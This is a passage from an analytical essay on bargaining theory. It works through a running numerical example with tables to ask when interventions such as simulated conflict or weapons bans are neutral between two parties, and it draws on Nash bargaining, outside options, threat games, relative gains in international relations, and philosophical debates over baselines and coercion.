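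This can naturally be interpreted as an intervention. Suppose that when talks between A and B collapse, they fight half the time, and an arbitrator imposes a split of 0.7 and 0.3 the other half. The expected payoffs from failed talks are then the average of (0.5, 0.1) from fighting and (0.7, 0.3) from arbitration, which is (0.6, 0.2). Arbitration that imposes what the parties would have agreed on anyway is neutral, however often it occurs. If the arbitrator instead split the resource equally half the time, the expected payoffs from failed talks would be (0.5, 0.3) and A's negotiated share would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, so the intervention would not be neutral.

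Moving the disagreement point in one agent's favour takes it off the line. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that under the best-known solutions, raising one agent's disagreement payoff while holding everything else fixed also raises that agent's agreed payoff. Bossert (1994) explains that a higher disagreement payoff increases an agent's bargaining power, so the agent should at least not lose by it. Bossert also describes Thomson's stricter requirement that nobody else should gain. With two agents on the frontier, this adds nothing, since one can gain only if the other loses. In a dispute among three or more, making conflict less harmful to one party might also help another.

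### Other solutions give other verdicts

Economists have proposed several alternatives to Nash's solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get if the other received only its disagreement payoff. The egalitarian solution gives both agents equal gains, which assumes that their utilities are directly comparable. On the running example's straight-line frontier, both solutions give A and B the same payoffs as Nash's.

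It does make a difference when the frontier is curved. Suppose A cares less and less about each additional part of the resource, so that its utility is the square root of its share, while B's utility is simply its share. If A's utility is x, A has a share of x² and B has the rest. The frontier is then

y = 1 − x²

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's solution maximises x(1 − x²), which gives A a utility of about 0.577 and B about 0.667. At that solution, a small gain for A reduces B's utility by about 1.15 times as much, so the line of neutral points passes through the origin with a slope of about 1.15. An intervention that moves the disagreement point along this line to about (0.20, 0.23) makes failure less bad for both without changing Nash's solution.

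Someone using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would say that B has become stronger. Before the change, each agent could get at most 1. Now A can get at most 0.88, because B won't accept less than 0.23, and B can get at most 0.96. Measured from the new disagreement point, A's largest possible gain is 0.68 and B's is 0.73, so the solution gives A less.

| Disagreement point | A's utility, Nash | A's utility, Kalai–Smorodinsky | A's utility, egalitarian |
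|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| (0.20, 0.23) | 0.577 | 0.590 | 0.604 |
| (0.20, 0.20) | 0.587 | 0.601 | 0.618 |

Equal savings, in the last row, are neutral under the egalitarian solution, but they now give A a small advantage under Nash's solution and B an advantage under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The last row also shows that the property Peters and van Damme used doesn't hold for every solution. The point (0.20, 0.20) lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to the original Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, yet moving the disagreement point there changes the agreement. An arbitrator who sometimes imposed the usual Kalai–Smorodinsky terms would therefore make the agreement worse for A. Some solutions other than Nash's do have the property. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a similar condition to characterise a family of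 weighted egalitarian solutions, in which the agents' gains keep a fixed ratio.

The shifts in this example are modest. The largest, under Kalai–Smorodinsky, reduces A's share of the resource from about 38% to 35%. Still, a designer who calls an intervention neutral because it wouldn't change the agreement has to say which theory of agreement they are using, at least when the parties are not simply dividing something that both value in proportion to the amount.

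### When conflict is an outside option

So far, we have assumed that A's payoff from fighting affects the terms even when A would much rather settle. This is doubtful if war is something A would have to choose, because it is then an outside option, a payoff an agent can take by walking away. An outside option affects the terms only if it beats what the agent would get from bargaining.

The distinction comes from models that describe the bargaining itself. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two players who take turns making offers. In one version the players are impatient, and in the other each refusal carries some risk that negotiations will break down. As the impatience or the risk becomes negligible, both versions lead to the Nash solution, provided one chooses the right disagreement point. According to the 1989 survey,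 that point is what the players get after a breakdown if fear of one drives them to agree, or what they get from negotiating forever without agreeing if impatience does.

The option to walk away works differently, because it affects the bargain only if leaving is better than continuing to bargain. Suppose A would get 0.5 by continuing and could leave for 0.45. B can ignore a threat to leave, because A would be worse off carrying it out. If A could leave for 0.6 instead, B would have to offer 0.6 but no more, since A would accept that. In the model, a player must hear the other side's offer before leaving but can leave as soon as it refuses, so the other side always has a last chance to stop it from leaving.

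Now treat the war between A and B as an option of this kind. Assume they are equally patient and get nothing during the talks, so they would split the resource equally if war were not an option. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B. Neither value exceeds 0.5, so A still gets 0.5. If an intervention removes all the costs of fighting, war becomes worth 0.6 to A, and B has to offer A that much. A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas it fell from 0.7 to 0.6 when war was the disagreement point.

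| Intervention | A's terms if war is the disagreement point | A's terms if war is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Remove all costs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Halve both costs | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Cut each cost by 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Remove only B's cost | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The equal absolute cut, which was neutral before, now gives A another tenth of the resource. Removing B's cost was a large gain for B before and now has no effect, because even a costless war is worth only 0.4 to B. On this view, an intervention is neutral as long as it doesn't make either side prefer war to an equal split. A starts out indifferent between the two, so any reduction in its cost of war improves its terms.

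The right treatment depends on how wars begin and what happens during them. A war that either side can start deliberately is an outside option. A war that breaks out by accident while talks continue, for example because a border patrol opens fire, is a breakdown. A conflict that continues during the negotiations, as a strike often does, resembles an impasse. According to Binmore and colleagues' survey, the right disagreement payoffs for wage bargaining during a strike are what each side receives while the strike lasts. Strike pay would therefore affect the wage directly, while a job elsewhere would matter only if it paid better than the settlement.

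Real disputes can combine these features, and the survey gives a formula for the mixture of impatience and accidental breakdown. If accidents happen at a rate λ and both sides discount the future at a rate ρ, each breakdown payoff counts with weight

w = λ / (λ + ρ)

With war payoffs of 0.5 and 0.1, A's terms before the intervention are 0.5 + 0.2w. Suppose either side can also start the war deliberately. Once the intervention removes the costs of war, A can always secure 0.6 by fighting, so B will offer exactly that. A's terms rise if w is less than one half and fall if it is more. If w is exactly one half, they stay at 0.6, and removing every cost of war is neutral. To tell whether the intervention helps A, we would need to know how the danger of an accident compares with the sides' impatience, which is hard to estimate in any real dispute.

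Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two ways of modelling an outside option. Pairs of people bargained by alternating offers over £7, which shrank as they delayed. One player could leave and take £0, £2 or £4, depending on the condition. If this option were a disagreement payoff, that player should get about £3.50, £4.50 or £5.50. If it matters only when it is worth more than what the player would get by bargaining without it, the player should get roughly half in the first two cases and £4 in the third. The second prediction did better. Agreements tended to be near an equal split when the option was worth £0 or £2, and near £4 when it was worth £4.

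This is good evidence against automatically treating whatever people could get elsewhere as the disagreement point. It is weaker evidence for the strategic reasoning behind the rival prediction, because people who like equal splits, and depart from them only as far as necessary to stop the other person from leaving, would behave in much the same way. Also, the option in the laboratory was a payment for leaving, and taking it harmed the other player only by ending the bargaining.

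The theory's predictions also depend on the details of the model. The 1989 survey describes a variant by Shaked in which a player can leave immediately after the other refuses its offer, as when traders make quick deals over the telephone. A player can then present an offer as final, and the other believes it in some equilibria but not in others. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who has received a better offer from elsewhere. If worker and employer are patient enough, any wage between the outside offer and the entire surplus can be an equilibrium, and the worker sometimes leaves. If wars resemble these cases, the theory doesn't determine how far less harmful conflict would shift the terms.

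Economists have not settled on how to treat the disagreement point in applied work either. *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis* (2022) points out that neither of the two standard justifications for Nash's solution fits the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs, and develops another model to support using the solution in markets. Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish outside options from disagreement payoffs when groups can break away from a larger bargain. Players' disagreement payoffs are subtracted in Nash's product, while a group's threat to leave only limits which agreements are possible. By contrast, a model that Sákovics helped develop assumes that the agreement depends on how an open conflict between the parties would turn out, so the cost of fighting shapes the terms even if nobody would choose to fight.

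### Threats the parties choose

In all these cases the payoffs from conflict are given. In his 1953 paper, Nash let the players determine them. Each player first commits to a threat, a strategy it will carry out if they don't agree. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the players then bargain as before. Since they end up on the frontier, any change of threat that improves one player's terms worsens the other's. Nash proved that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

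When the players divide a resource worth 1, the Nash terms give A half of it plus half of the difference d_A − d_B, so A wants the threat that makes this difference as large as possible. A will choose a threat that lowers its own conflict payoff if the threat lowers B's by more.

Suppose A has a weapon that would devastate B but also do considerable harm to A. If A used it, the payoffs would be 0.3 for A and −0.4 for B, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 in an ordinary war. The difference between the payoffs rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which raises A's payoff from a settlement from 0.7 to 0.85. A treaty that bans the weapon returns A's settlement payoff to 0.7.

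The ban makes failure better for both sides, by 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, but A still has reason to resist it. If bargaining fails 20% of the time, the ban lowers A's expected payoff from 0.74 to 0.66 and raises B's from 0.04 to 0.26. The combined payoff rises by 0.14. A would accept the ban only if bargaining failed more than about 43% of the time, because the expected harm to A from carrying out its threat would then outweigh the benefit of the better terms it gets with the weapon.

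A ban could avoid this shift if B paid A 0.15 whenever talks failed. Failure would then be worth 0.65 to A and −0.05 to B, which is better for both than the weapon and keeps the difference between their payoffs at 0.7. Some people will find it perverse that B would be paying A for a threat A was no longer allowed to make. Whether power based on threats deserves to be preserved depends on the baseline one chooses.

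This all assumes that B believes the threat. If talks fail, A would rather fight the ordinary war, worth 0.5 to it, than use the weapon and get 0.3. As the 1989 survey emphasises, Nash's theory of threats makes sense only if the threats are conditional commitments. If A can't commit itself, B can disregard the weapon, and A's terms were 0.7 even before the ban. The ban then doesn't affect the bargaining, although it may still prevent a disaster if someone acts irrationally or by mistake. The effect of banning a weapon on bargaining power therefore depends on how well its owner can commit to using it. AI systems that can read each other's code, like the ones in DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's work on program games, might be much better at this than governments.

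The ban's effect also depends on what A would threaten instead. Suppose A has a less destructive weapon that would leave A with 0.4 and B with −0.15. With the worst weapon banned, A threatens to use this one and still gets 0.775, so the ban takes away only half of what A had gained.

B may have severe threats of its own. Suppose that using B's weapon in an otherwise ordinary war would give A 0 and B −0.2, and that using both weapons would give A −0.2 and B −0.6. A's terms then depend on both threats:

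| | B threatens ordinary war | B threatens its weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens ordinary war | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A threatens its weapon | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Each side does better by threatening to use its weapon, whatever the other does, so both make the threat. A then gets 0.7, just as it would if neither weapon existed. A treaty that bans both weapons improves the disagreement point by 0.7 for each side and leaves the terms unchanged. If the treaty bound only A, B would keep its threat and A would get only 0.6.

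## Neutrality in each side's expected share

A side's expected payoff combines what it gets when talks fail with what it gets when they succeed. A ban on A's worst weapon can make failed talks less harmful to A and still lower A's expected payoff, because A may get less when talks succeed. One can judge an intervention by comparing each side's expected payoff with and without it, whatever causes the difference.

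In the running example, A can expect 0.66 and B 0.26 as long as 20% of their disputes end in real fights. Eliminating the waste from these fights adds 0.08 to their combined total. Whether that is neutral depends on how A and B share the 0.08, and there are at least four ways to measure neutrality.

### Sharing the savings

The least demanding measure requires that neither side's expected payoff falls. Any division that gives A between 0.66 and 0.74 meets it, including one in which A takes the entire 0.08. This is more a condition for consent than for neutrality, because it rules out only deals that would leave one side worse off.

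A stricter measure requires both sides to gain equally. Each then gets 0.04, so A expects 0.70 and B expects 0.30.

A designer could instead keep each side's fraction of the total constant. A now expects 0.66 out of 0.92, or about 71.7%. If A keeps that fraction when the total rises to 1, it gets 0.717 and B gets 0.283.

One can also keep each side's fraction of the surplus constant, meaning the amount by which their payoffs exceed the disagreement point. Real war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, so each side's expected surplus is 0.16, half of the total. If they still take half each when the total surplus rises to 0.4, the result is again 0.70 and 0.30. This assumes that the surplus is still measured from a real war, because a simulated war leaves no surplus to divide.

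Simulated conflict with unchanged demands gives yet another division, with 0.02 going to A and 0.06 to B.

| Division of the 0.08 | A expects | B expects | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conflict, same demands | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Equal gains | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Constant fractions of the total | 0.717 | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

Any of these can be called neutral. With simulated conflict, each side avoids its own losses from conflict, and neither transfers anything to the other. With equal gains, A's lead over B stays at 0.40. With constant fractions, A still gets about 2.5 times as much as B. Feldman, who studies how groups divide the gains from cooperation, notes that people generally regard equal and proportional division as the two fundamental models of fairness.

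A and B could turn the simulated-conflict division into either of the other two by having B pay A after each simulated fight. A payment of 0.1 produces equal gains, and a payment of about 0.19 produces constant fractions. The 0.1 payment is also the one that keeps the disagreement point neutral under Nash's solution.

Equal gains and constant fractions almost never agree. Let u_A and u_B be the expected payoffs without the intervention, T their total (assumed positive), and G the amount that the intervention adds. Equal gains give A u_A + G/2, while constant fractions give A u_A + G × u_A/T. Since T = u_A + u_B, constant fractions give A more by

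G × (u_A − u_B) / (2T)

The change in each side's expected share is zero only if the intervention adds nothing or the two sides already expected the same payoff. For A and B, the change is 0.08 × 0.40 / 1.84, or about 0.017.

The gap is small here because A and B rarely fight. If they always fought, their expected payoffs would be 0.5 and 0.1, and ending the waste would add 0.4 to the total. Equal gains would give A 0.70, while constant fractions would give it 0.83.

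Constant fractions stop making sense if conflict is destructive enough. With A's devastating weapon in use, failed talks are worth 0.3 to A and −0.4 to B, for a total of −0.1. If talks always failed, A's "fraction" of the total would be −3 and B's would be 4. Keeping those fractions while the total rose to 1 would give A −3 and B 4.

### The choice of scale

These comparisons treat A's and B's payoffs as amounts of the same thing. Utilities in bargaining theory usually can't be compared this way, because the zero and the unit of each agent's scale are arbitrary. Adding 1 to all of B's utilities, or doubling them, wouldn't change any of B's choices.

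Suppose we add 1 to each of B's payoffs. Without the intervention, A now gets 0.66 and B gets 1.26, so A's share of the total is 34% instead of 72%. The intervention raises the total from 1.92 to 2, so if A keeps its 34% share, it gets about 0.69. Without the added 1, A would get 0.72 under the same test.

Whether the two sides gain equally depends on the unit of each side's utility scale but not on its zero, because adding a constant to a payoff doesn't change how much it rises. If we double B's utilities, each 0.01 of the resource counts as 0.02 for B, and equal gains then require A to receive two thirds of the savings.

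| Change to B's scale | A expects, equal gains | A expects, constant fractions of the total | A expects, constant fractions of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.700 |
| Add 1 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.700 |
| Double | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.700 |

Neither change affects the surplus measure, for the same reason that neither affects Nash's solution. Adding a constant to all of B's payoffs raises its disagreement payoff by the same amount, so B's gain over disagreement stays the same. Doubling B's payoffs doubles Nash's product at every possible agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

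Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a division at the core of bargaining theory over whether utilities have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. The egalitarian solution requires that they do, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be used even if utilities are meaningless numbers.

Tests of equal gains or constant fractions of the total therefore need a common unit. The running example has one because A and B are dividing a physical resource and measure their losses in the same terms. In a real war, someone would have to convert deaths and ruined cities into territory or money. If the conversion uses what each side would pay to avoid those losses, a poor country's losses may look small only because it can't pay much.

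### What comparison makes possible

In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) worked out the consequences of comparing utilities between agents. A proportional solution starts at the disagreement point and raises the agents' payoffs in a fixed ratio until no further increase is feasible. The egalitarian solution is the case where the ratio is 1 to 1.

All three divisions of the 0.08 can come from proportional rules that start from A's and B's expected payoffs without the intervention. The rules differ in the ratio of A's gain to B's. For equal gains, the ratio is 1 to 1. For constant fractions, it is 0.66 to 0.26, the ratio of the payoffs A and B already expected. For simulated conflict with unchanged demands, it is 1 to 3, the ratio of their costs of fighting. Calling only one of these divisions neutral is therefore a claim about which ratio is right.

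Under a fixed ratio, nobody loses when more outcomes become possible, a property called monotonicity. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended egalitarian solutions to larger groups and showed that these are the only monotonic solutions that meet some other weak conditions. Egalitarian solutions give members of a group equal compensation for cooperating, measured in utilities that can be compared between people.

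Nash's solution lacks this property. Suppose a rule caps A's share of the resource at 0.6, and a real war still follows if bargaining fails. Nash's solution then gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Lifting the cap keeps every old agreement available and adds new ones, but B's share falls to 0.3. If the solution instead gives both sides equal gains over the disagreement point, each gains only 0.1 while the cap applies. A gets 0.6, B gets 0.2, and 0.2 of the resource goes unused. Lifting the cap then raises A's share to 0.7 and B's to 0.3.

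Monotonicity would be useful for a series of interventions, because no side would have reason to block a step that made more agreements possible. But it can be wasteful. Under the cap, A and B waste a fifth of the resource to keep their gains equal. The mathematics also doesn't determine which ratio A and B should fix.

### Bargaining weight

In economics, bargaining power often means something narrower than a side's share. The asymmetric Nash solution gives each side a weight and maximises

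(x_A − d_A)^α × (x_B − d_B)^(1 − α)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is A's weight. Nash's original solution has α = 1/2. When the parties divide a resource worth 1, A gets its disagreement payoff plus a fraction α of the surplus:

x_A = d_A + α(1 − d_A − d_B)

A high weight might reflect patience or skill at negotiating. The weight determines how the parties divide the surplus, which in the running example is the sum of their costs of fighting. The table shows A's terms at two weights as an intervention reduces those costs.

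| Costs of fighting | A's terms if α = 1/2 | A's terms if α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Halved | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Removed | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A's weight stays the same down each column while its share falls. A skilled negotiator loses more than an average one, because without costly conflict there is no surplus to bargain over. Someone who defines power as weight could say that removing all the costs left A's power unchanged, even though the weight would no longer add anything to A's share.

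The two ideas of power also lead to different conclusions if the terms don't change. Suppose the costs fall by half and, out of habit, A and B keep settling at 0.7 and 0.3. The surplus is now 0.2, of which A gets 0.15. An economist who inferred weights from the settlement would conclude that A's weight had risen from 1/2 to 3/4, although A's share is still 0.7.

The terms and the weights both stay constant only if the two sides' savings are proportional to their weights. If each side's weight is 1/2, they must save equal amounts. If A's weight is 3/4, A must save three times as much as B. This gives a reason to choose a particular ratio of savings, but only to someone who already knows the weights.

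Harsanyi gave a way to describe what A loses when conflict becomes less costly. According to Rausser and Swinnen, only sociologists had studied social power until Harsanyi applied game theory to it in the early 1960s. Other writers had proposed measuring A's power by the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that a measure should also include A's cost of exerting influence and B's cost of refusing. He defined the strength of A's power as B's cost of refusing.

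In the running example, B loses 0.2 if it refuses a share of 0.3 and fights. If the costs of fighting are halved, B loses only 0.05 by refusing, and if they are removed, B gains 0.1. So the strength of A's power over B declines even while B still accepts the old terms out of habit. A measure based only on B's behaviour would not show this decline.

John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, reasoned this way in a memo of June 1955, which Fearon quotes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Dulles thought that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that America's greater potential gave it "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". The arms race was costly for both countries, but he expected the Soviets to give in first. An agreement to end it would have saved both sides money, but it would also have removed a burden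 that was heavier for the Soviet Union, much as simulated conflict removes B's greater fear of war. Fearon treats this as a bargaining problem in which each side held out for better terms for ending the race.

### When gains become strength

The analysis so far has ignored any later effects of the payoffs. But if A and B will meet again, what each gains now may affect its later strength. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem. Grieco set it out in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a defence of realism, the school that emphasises that states must protect themselves because no authority stands above them. Realists argue that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if a rival would benefit more.

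Grieco represents a state's utility as its own payoff V minus a penalty for falling behind, where W is the other state's payoff:

U = V − k(W − V)

The coefficient k measures how much a state cares about the gap between the two sides' expected shares. Simulated conflict with unchanged demands raises A's expected share by 0.02 and B's by 0.06, so A would refuse it if k were above 0.5. Constant fractions give B the smaller gain, and B would refuse them if k were above 0.65. Equal gains don't change the gap, so both sides would accept them however large k was.

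Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states care about the gap between their gains because of the constraints they face, not because they value being ahead. In Powell's model, a rival's gain is dangerous when the cost of fighting is low enough that the rival might use its new strength. When fighting is too costly for that, cooperation becomes possible again. An intervention that makes war less costly could therefore give states more reason to worry about who gains from the next deal.

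Suppose that each side's chance of winning the next fight equals its share of A and B's combined resources today, and that each side actually receives its expected payoff. A's chance next time is then 71.7% without the intervention and 68% after simulated conflict with unchanged demands. If A and B return to real fights over an equally valuable prize, these worse odds lower A's expected payoff in that dispute by about 0.037. A's gain of 0.02 today makes up for this only if A values the next dispute at most slightly more than half as much as the current one.

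Keeping the fractions constant would leave A's odds at 71.7%. If strength depended instead on A's absolute lead, equal gains would leave the odds unchanged. Economists call the rule that turns resources into odds a contest success function. Two parties who care about future power therefore have a factual reason to prefer one measure over another, though they may well disagree about the facts.

A small shift can also grow. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide territory again and again. In each period, state 1 proposes a division and state 2 accepts it or fights a war that eliminates the loser. The territory each held in the previous period determines its odds. If the states are risk-neutral, a division that gives state 1 a share x will last when

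x = p(x) + c(1 − δ)

Here p(x) is state 1's chance of winning, c is state 2's cost of war, and δ is how much the states value the next period relative to the current one. The last term spreads the cost of war over all future periods. State 1's cost doesn't appear because state 1 makes all the offers.

Suppose that p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x over the relevant range and that c(1 − δ) = 0.05. The lasting division then gives state 1 a share of 0.60. An intervention that removes state 2's cost of war lowers that share to 0.50. With fixed odds, the share would fall by only 0.05, but the actual fall is twice as large because each piece of territory state 1 gives up also makes it weaker.

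In this example, an extra 0.10 of territory adds 5 percentage points to a state's odds. If it added more than 10 points, no interior division would be stable, and a small initial advantage could grow until one state had nearly or completely eliminated the other. Fearon associates the first case with defence dominance and the second with offence dominance. A small departure from neutrality matters much more under offence dominance, but it still need not cause war. Fearon finds that the states go on making peaceful concessions if they can divide the territory as finely as they like, they don't enjoy risk, and the odds change smoothly. The odds may not change smoothly at a mountain range, because taking the far side may bring a sudden military advantage.

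### When the relative-gains argument fails

According to Fearon's 1998 article, relative gains can block a deal that benefits both sides only if two conditions hold. The states must be unable to commit to not using their gains for later extortion, and unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their current relative power.

The usual remedy for broken promises, cooperating as long as the other side does, may not help with the commitment problem, because A may no longer be able to punish B once B has become stronger. But A and B could avoid the problem by choosing a division that keeps their relative strength the same. If each side's odds of winning depend on its fraction of the total, B can do this by paying A about 0.19 after each simulated fight. If they can't agree on the payment, the obstacle is an ordinary bargaining problem. Fearon also allows that very risk-averse states might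 prefer the status quo to every division if they are unsure how the gains will turn out.

Grieco replied to this kind of objection that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible that they would routinely settle such worries by bargaining. That seems right, but if states have signed an unequal deal, concern about relative gains did not prevent it.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) finds that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. A state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind others that go ahead without it. Snidal also finds that the concern matters much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International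 Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell's model leaves out other reasons to be sensitive to relative gains.

Fearon considers the evidence from trade slim. Studies by Grieco and Michael Mastanduno show that the United States, the European Community and Japan all bargained hard for relative advantage, but contain little evidence that any of them feared later threats or extortion. Mastanduno states that the immediate concern was economic well-being, not military security. A government that worries about the future of its high-technology firms has reason to want a larger share even if its trading partner could never use the gains against it.

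## Neutral compared with what: the choice of baseline

A baseline is the situation with which one compares an intervention when calling it neutral. For most of the running example, the only baseline has been one in which A and B fight an ordinary war about 20% of the time. A's devastating weapon complicates this. A settles for 0.85 while it can threaten to use the weapon, and for 0.7 once a treaty bans it. One could say that the treaty takes 0.15 from A, or that it returns to B what A had been extorting.

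None of the three tests settles which baseline to use. One preserves the status-quo outcome distribution, which may or may not include wars in which A uses the weapon. Another preserves the terms that the disagreement point supports, which could be 0.85 or 0.7. The third preserves A's share of the expected total, which is about 95% with the weapon (0.74 out of 0.78) but about 72% without it.

### Candidate baselines

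The simplest baseline is what each side holds today, such as 0.4 of the resource for A and 0.6 for B. Anyone can observe this division, which is one reason ceasefires often follow the front line.

A second candidate is what would have happened without the intervention. This is the usual way to measure an effect, but it requires a forecast, and the parties may disagree about it. Binding agreements don't remove this difficulty. Folk theorems in game theory show that players who can commit themselves can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, choosing one of those outcomes may still require the players to agree on what would have happened by default.

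The baseline can also be the balance of force, meaning what each side could get by fighting or threatening to fight. Or it can be what each would get if nobody coerced anyone. Without coercion, if neither A nor B has a prior claim to the resource and both get nothing when they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives each 0.5.

Here is how a settlement that gives A 0.7 and B 0.3 compares with each baseline:

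| Baseline | A and B get | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 0.40, 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Future without the ban, with fights 20% of the time | 0.74, 0.04 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Balance of force, all threats counted | 0.85, 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Balance of force, ordinary war only | 0.70, 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split with no threats | 0.50, 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

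A and B can agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether the settlement is neutral. The last row also depends on who owned what to begin with. If B had created the resource by its own work, a baseline without coercion would presumably give B all of it, and A's 0.7 would have been taken from B by coercion.

### Threats, offers and what people expect

Much of the philosophical discussion of baselines goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). As Çakır explains, Nozick analysed coercion through proposals, which include threats and offers. Roughly, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than in the normal, expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

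Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose an owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with the predicted course of events, but a threat compared with the morally expected course, in which nobody beats the slave.

The morally required course of events isn't always the right baseline, though. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will no longer sell him drugs for money, but will supply them if the customer beats somebody up. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs at all, yet this looks like a threat. Nozick suggested that when the normal course of events differs from the morally required one, the baseline should be whichever the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would rather not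 be beaten and the customer would rather buy drugs as usual, so both face threats.

Now suppose A has been using its weapon on B every year and offers to stop in return for a settlement of 0.85. The settlement leaves B better off than if the attacks continued as expected, but B would prefer never to have been attacked, so by Nozick's rule A is making a threat. A mediator who arranges this settlement helps both sides, but also helps A gain from its threat.

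Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how a demand changes the victim's situation, which requires a baseline for the victim. A coercer-focused account could start with A's weapon and what A does with it, and might identify coercion without first determining what B would otherwise have received. That would help someone who wants to ban coercive threats, but they would still need another way to decide what settlement should replace 0.85.

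### Whether gains from force belong in the starting position

The economist James Buchanan included the advantages people gain by fighting in his baseline. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) begins with anarchy, in which people spend resources on taking things from each other and defending what they have. This eventually produces what Buchanan called a natural distribution. Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* explains that this distribution is inefficient because people waste resources, including lives, on predation and defence. They can all gain by agreeing to disarm and then defining rights, setting up a state to enforce them and choosing rules for collective decisions. But they negotiate from the natural distribution, so those who were better at fighting start with more.

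Buchanan accepted this openly. *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) discusses a passage in which Buchanan allows for personal inequality in the natural equilibrium and adds that agreement may be impossible until someone makes a unilateral transfer. B's payment of 0.15 to A whenever talks fail, which would make the weapons ban neutral, is such a transfer. Buchanan even considered that the weak might accept something like a slave contract if it left them better off than anarchy did.

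Some of his critics infer that abolishing slavery would have required the slave owners' consent. Britain came close to acting on that principle in 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and voted £20 million in compensation to the owners but nothing to the enslaved people.

Buchanan's reason for starting from force was partly practical. He argued in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of the same book, that people will widely accept a set of rights only if it falls within their "renegotiation expectations", the range of terms they might expect if everyone bargained again. This range varies between communities and over time because people differ in their real and supposed strengths, so Buchanan concluded that no idealised general standard could replace it. Boettke defends him in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) by reading his acceptance of the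 status quo as purely analytical, a claim about where negotiations must start and not about whether that starting point is fair. A designer could accept that claim and still decline to call the resulting settlement neutral.

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He imagined masters who force slaves to serve them. Both sides would be better off without the coercion, so the masters free the slaves in return for a promise to keep serving voluntarily. The former slaves then ask why they should keep the promise, since only the masters' power to beat them made it attractive. Gauthier therefore excluded from the starting position anything a party had gained by making another worse off. He argued that a rational person has no reason to comply with a bargain that preserves gains from coercion, and that complying would invite more coercion.

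Suppose A and B settle at 0.85 and A then scraps its weapon. An ordinary war would now support terms of 0.7, so B has good reason to reopen the settlement. But if A can easily rebuild the weapon, B gains nothing by reopening it, and Buchanan's renegotiation expectations still favour 0.85. Gauthier's point about compliance is therefore strong when disarmament is hard to reverse. Even then, it lowers the settlement only to 0.7, because A can still fight an ordinary war. Getting from 0.7 to 0.5 requires either the moral claim that the proceeds of ordinary force don't count either, or B's willingness to fight rather than accept an unfair deal.

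### Helping both sides equally

An outsider might avoid judging A's threats by treating the two sides alike. Alan Montefiore, in *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), defined neutrality as doing one's best to help or hinder the parties to an equal degree. He also saw how hard this is. If two children quarrel and each asks their father for support, he may know that the older, stronger child will win unless he intervenes, so staying out treats them alike but also decides the quarrel.

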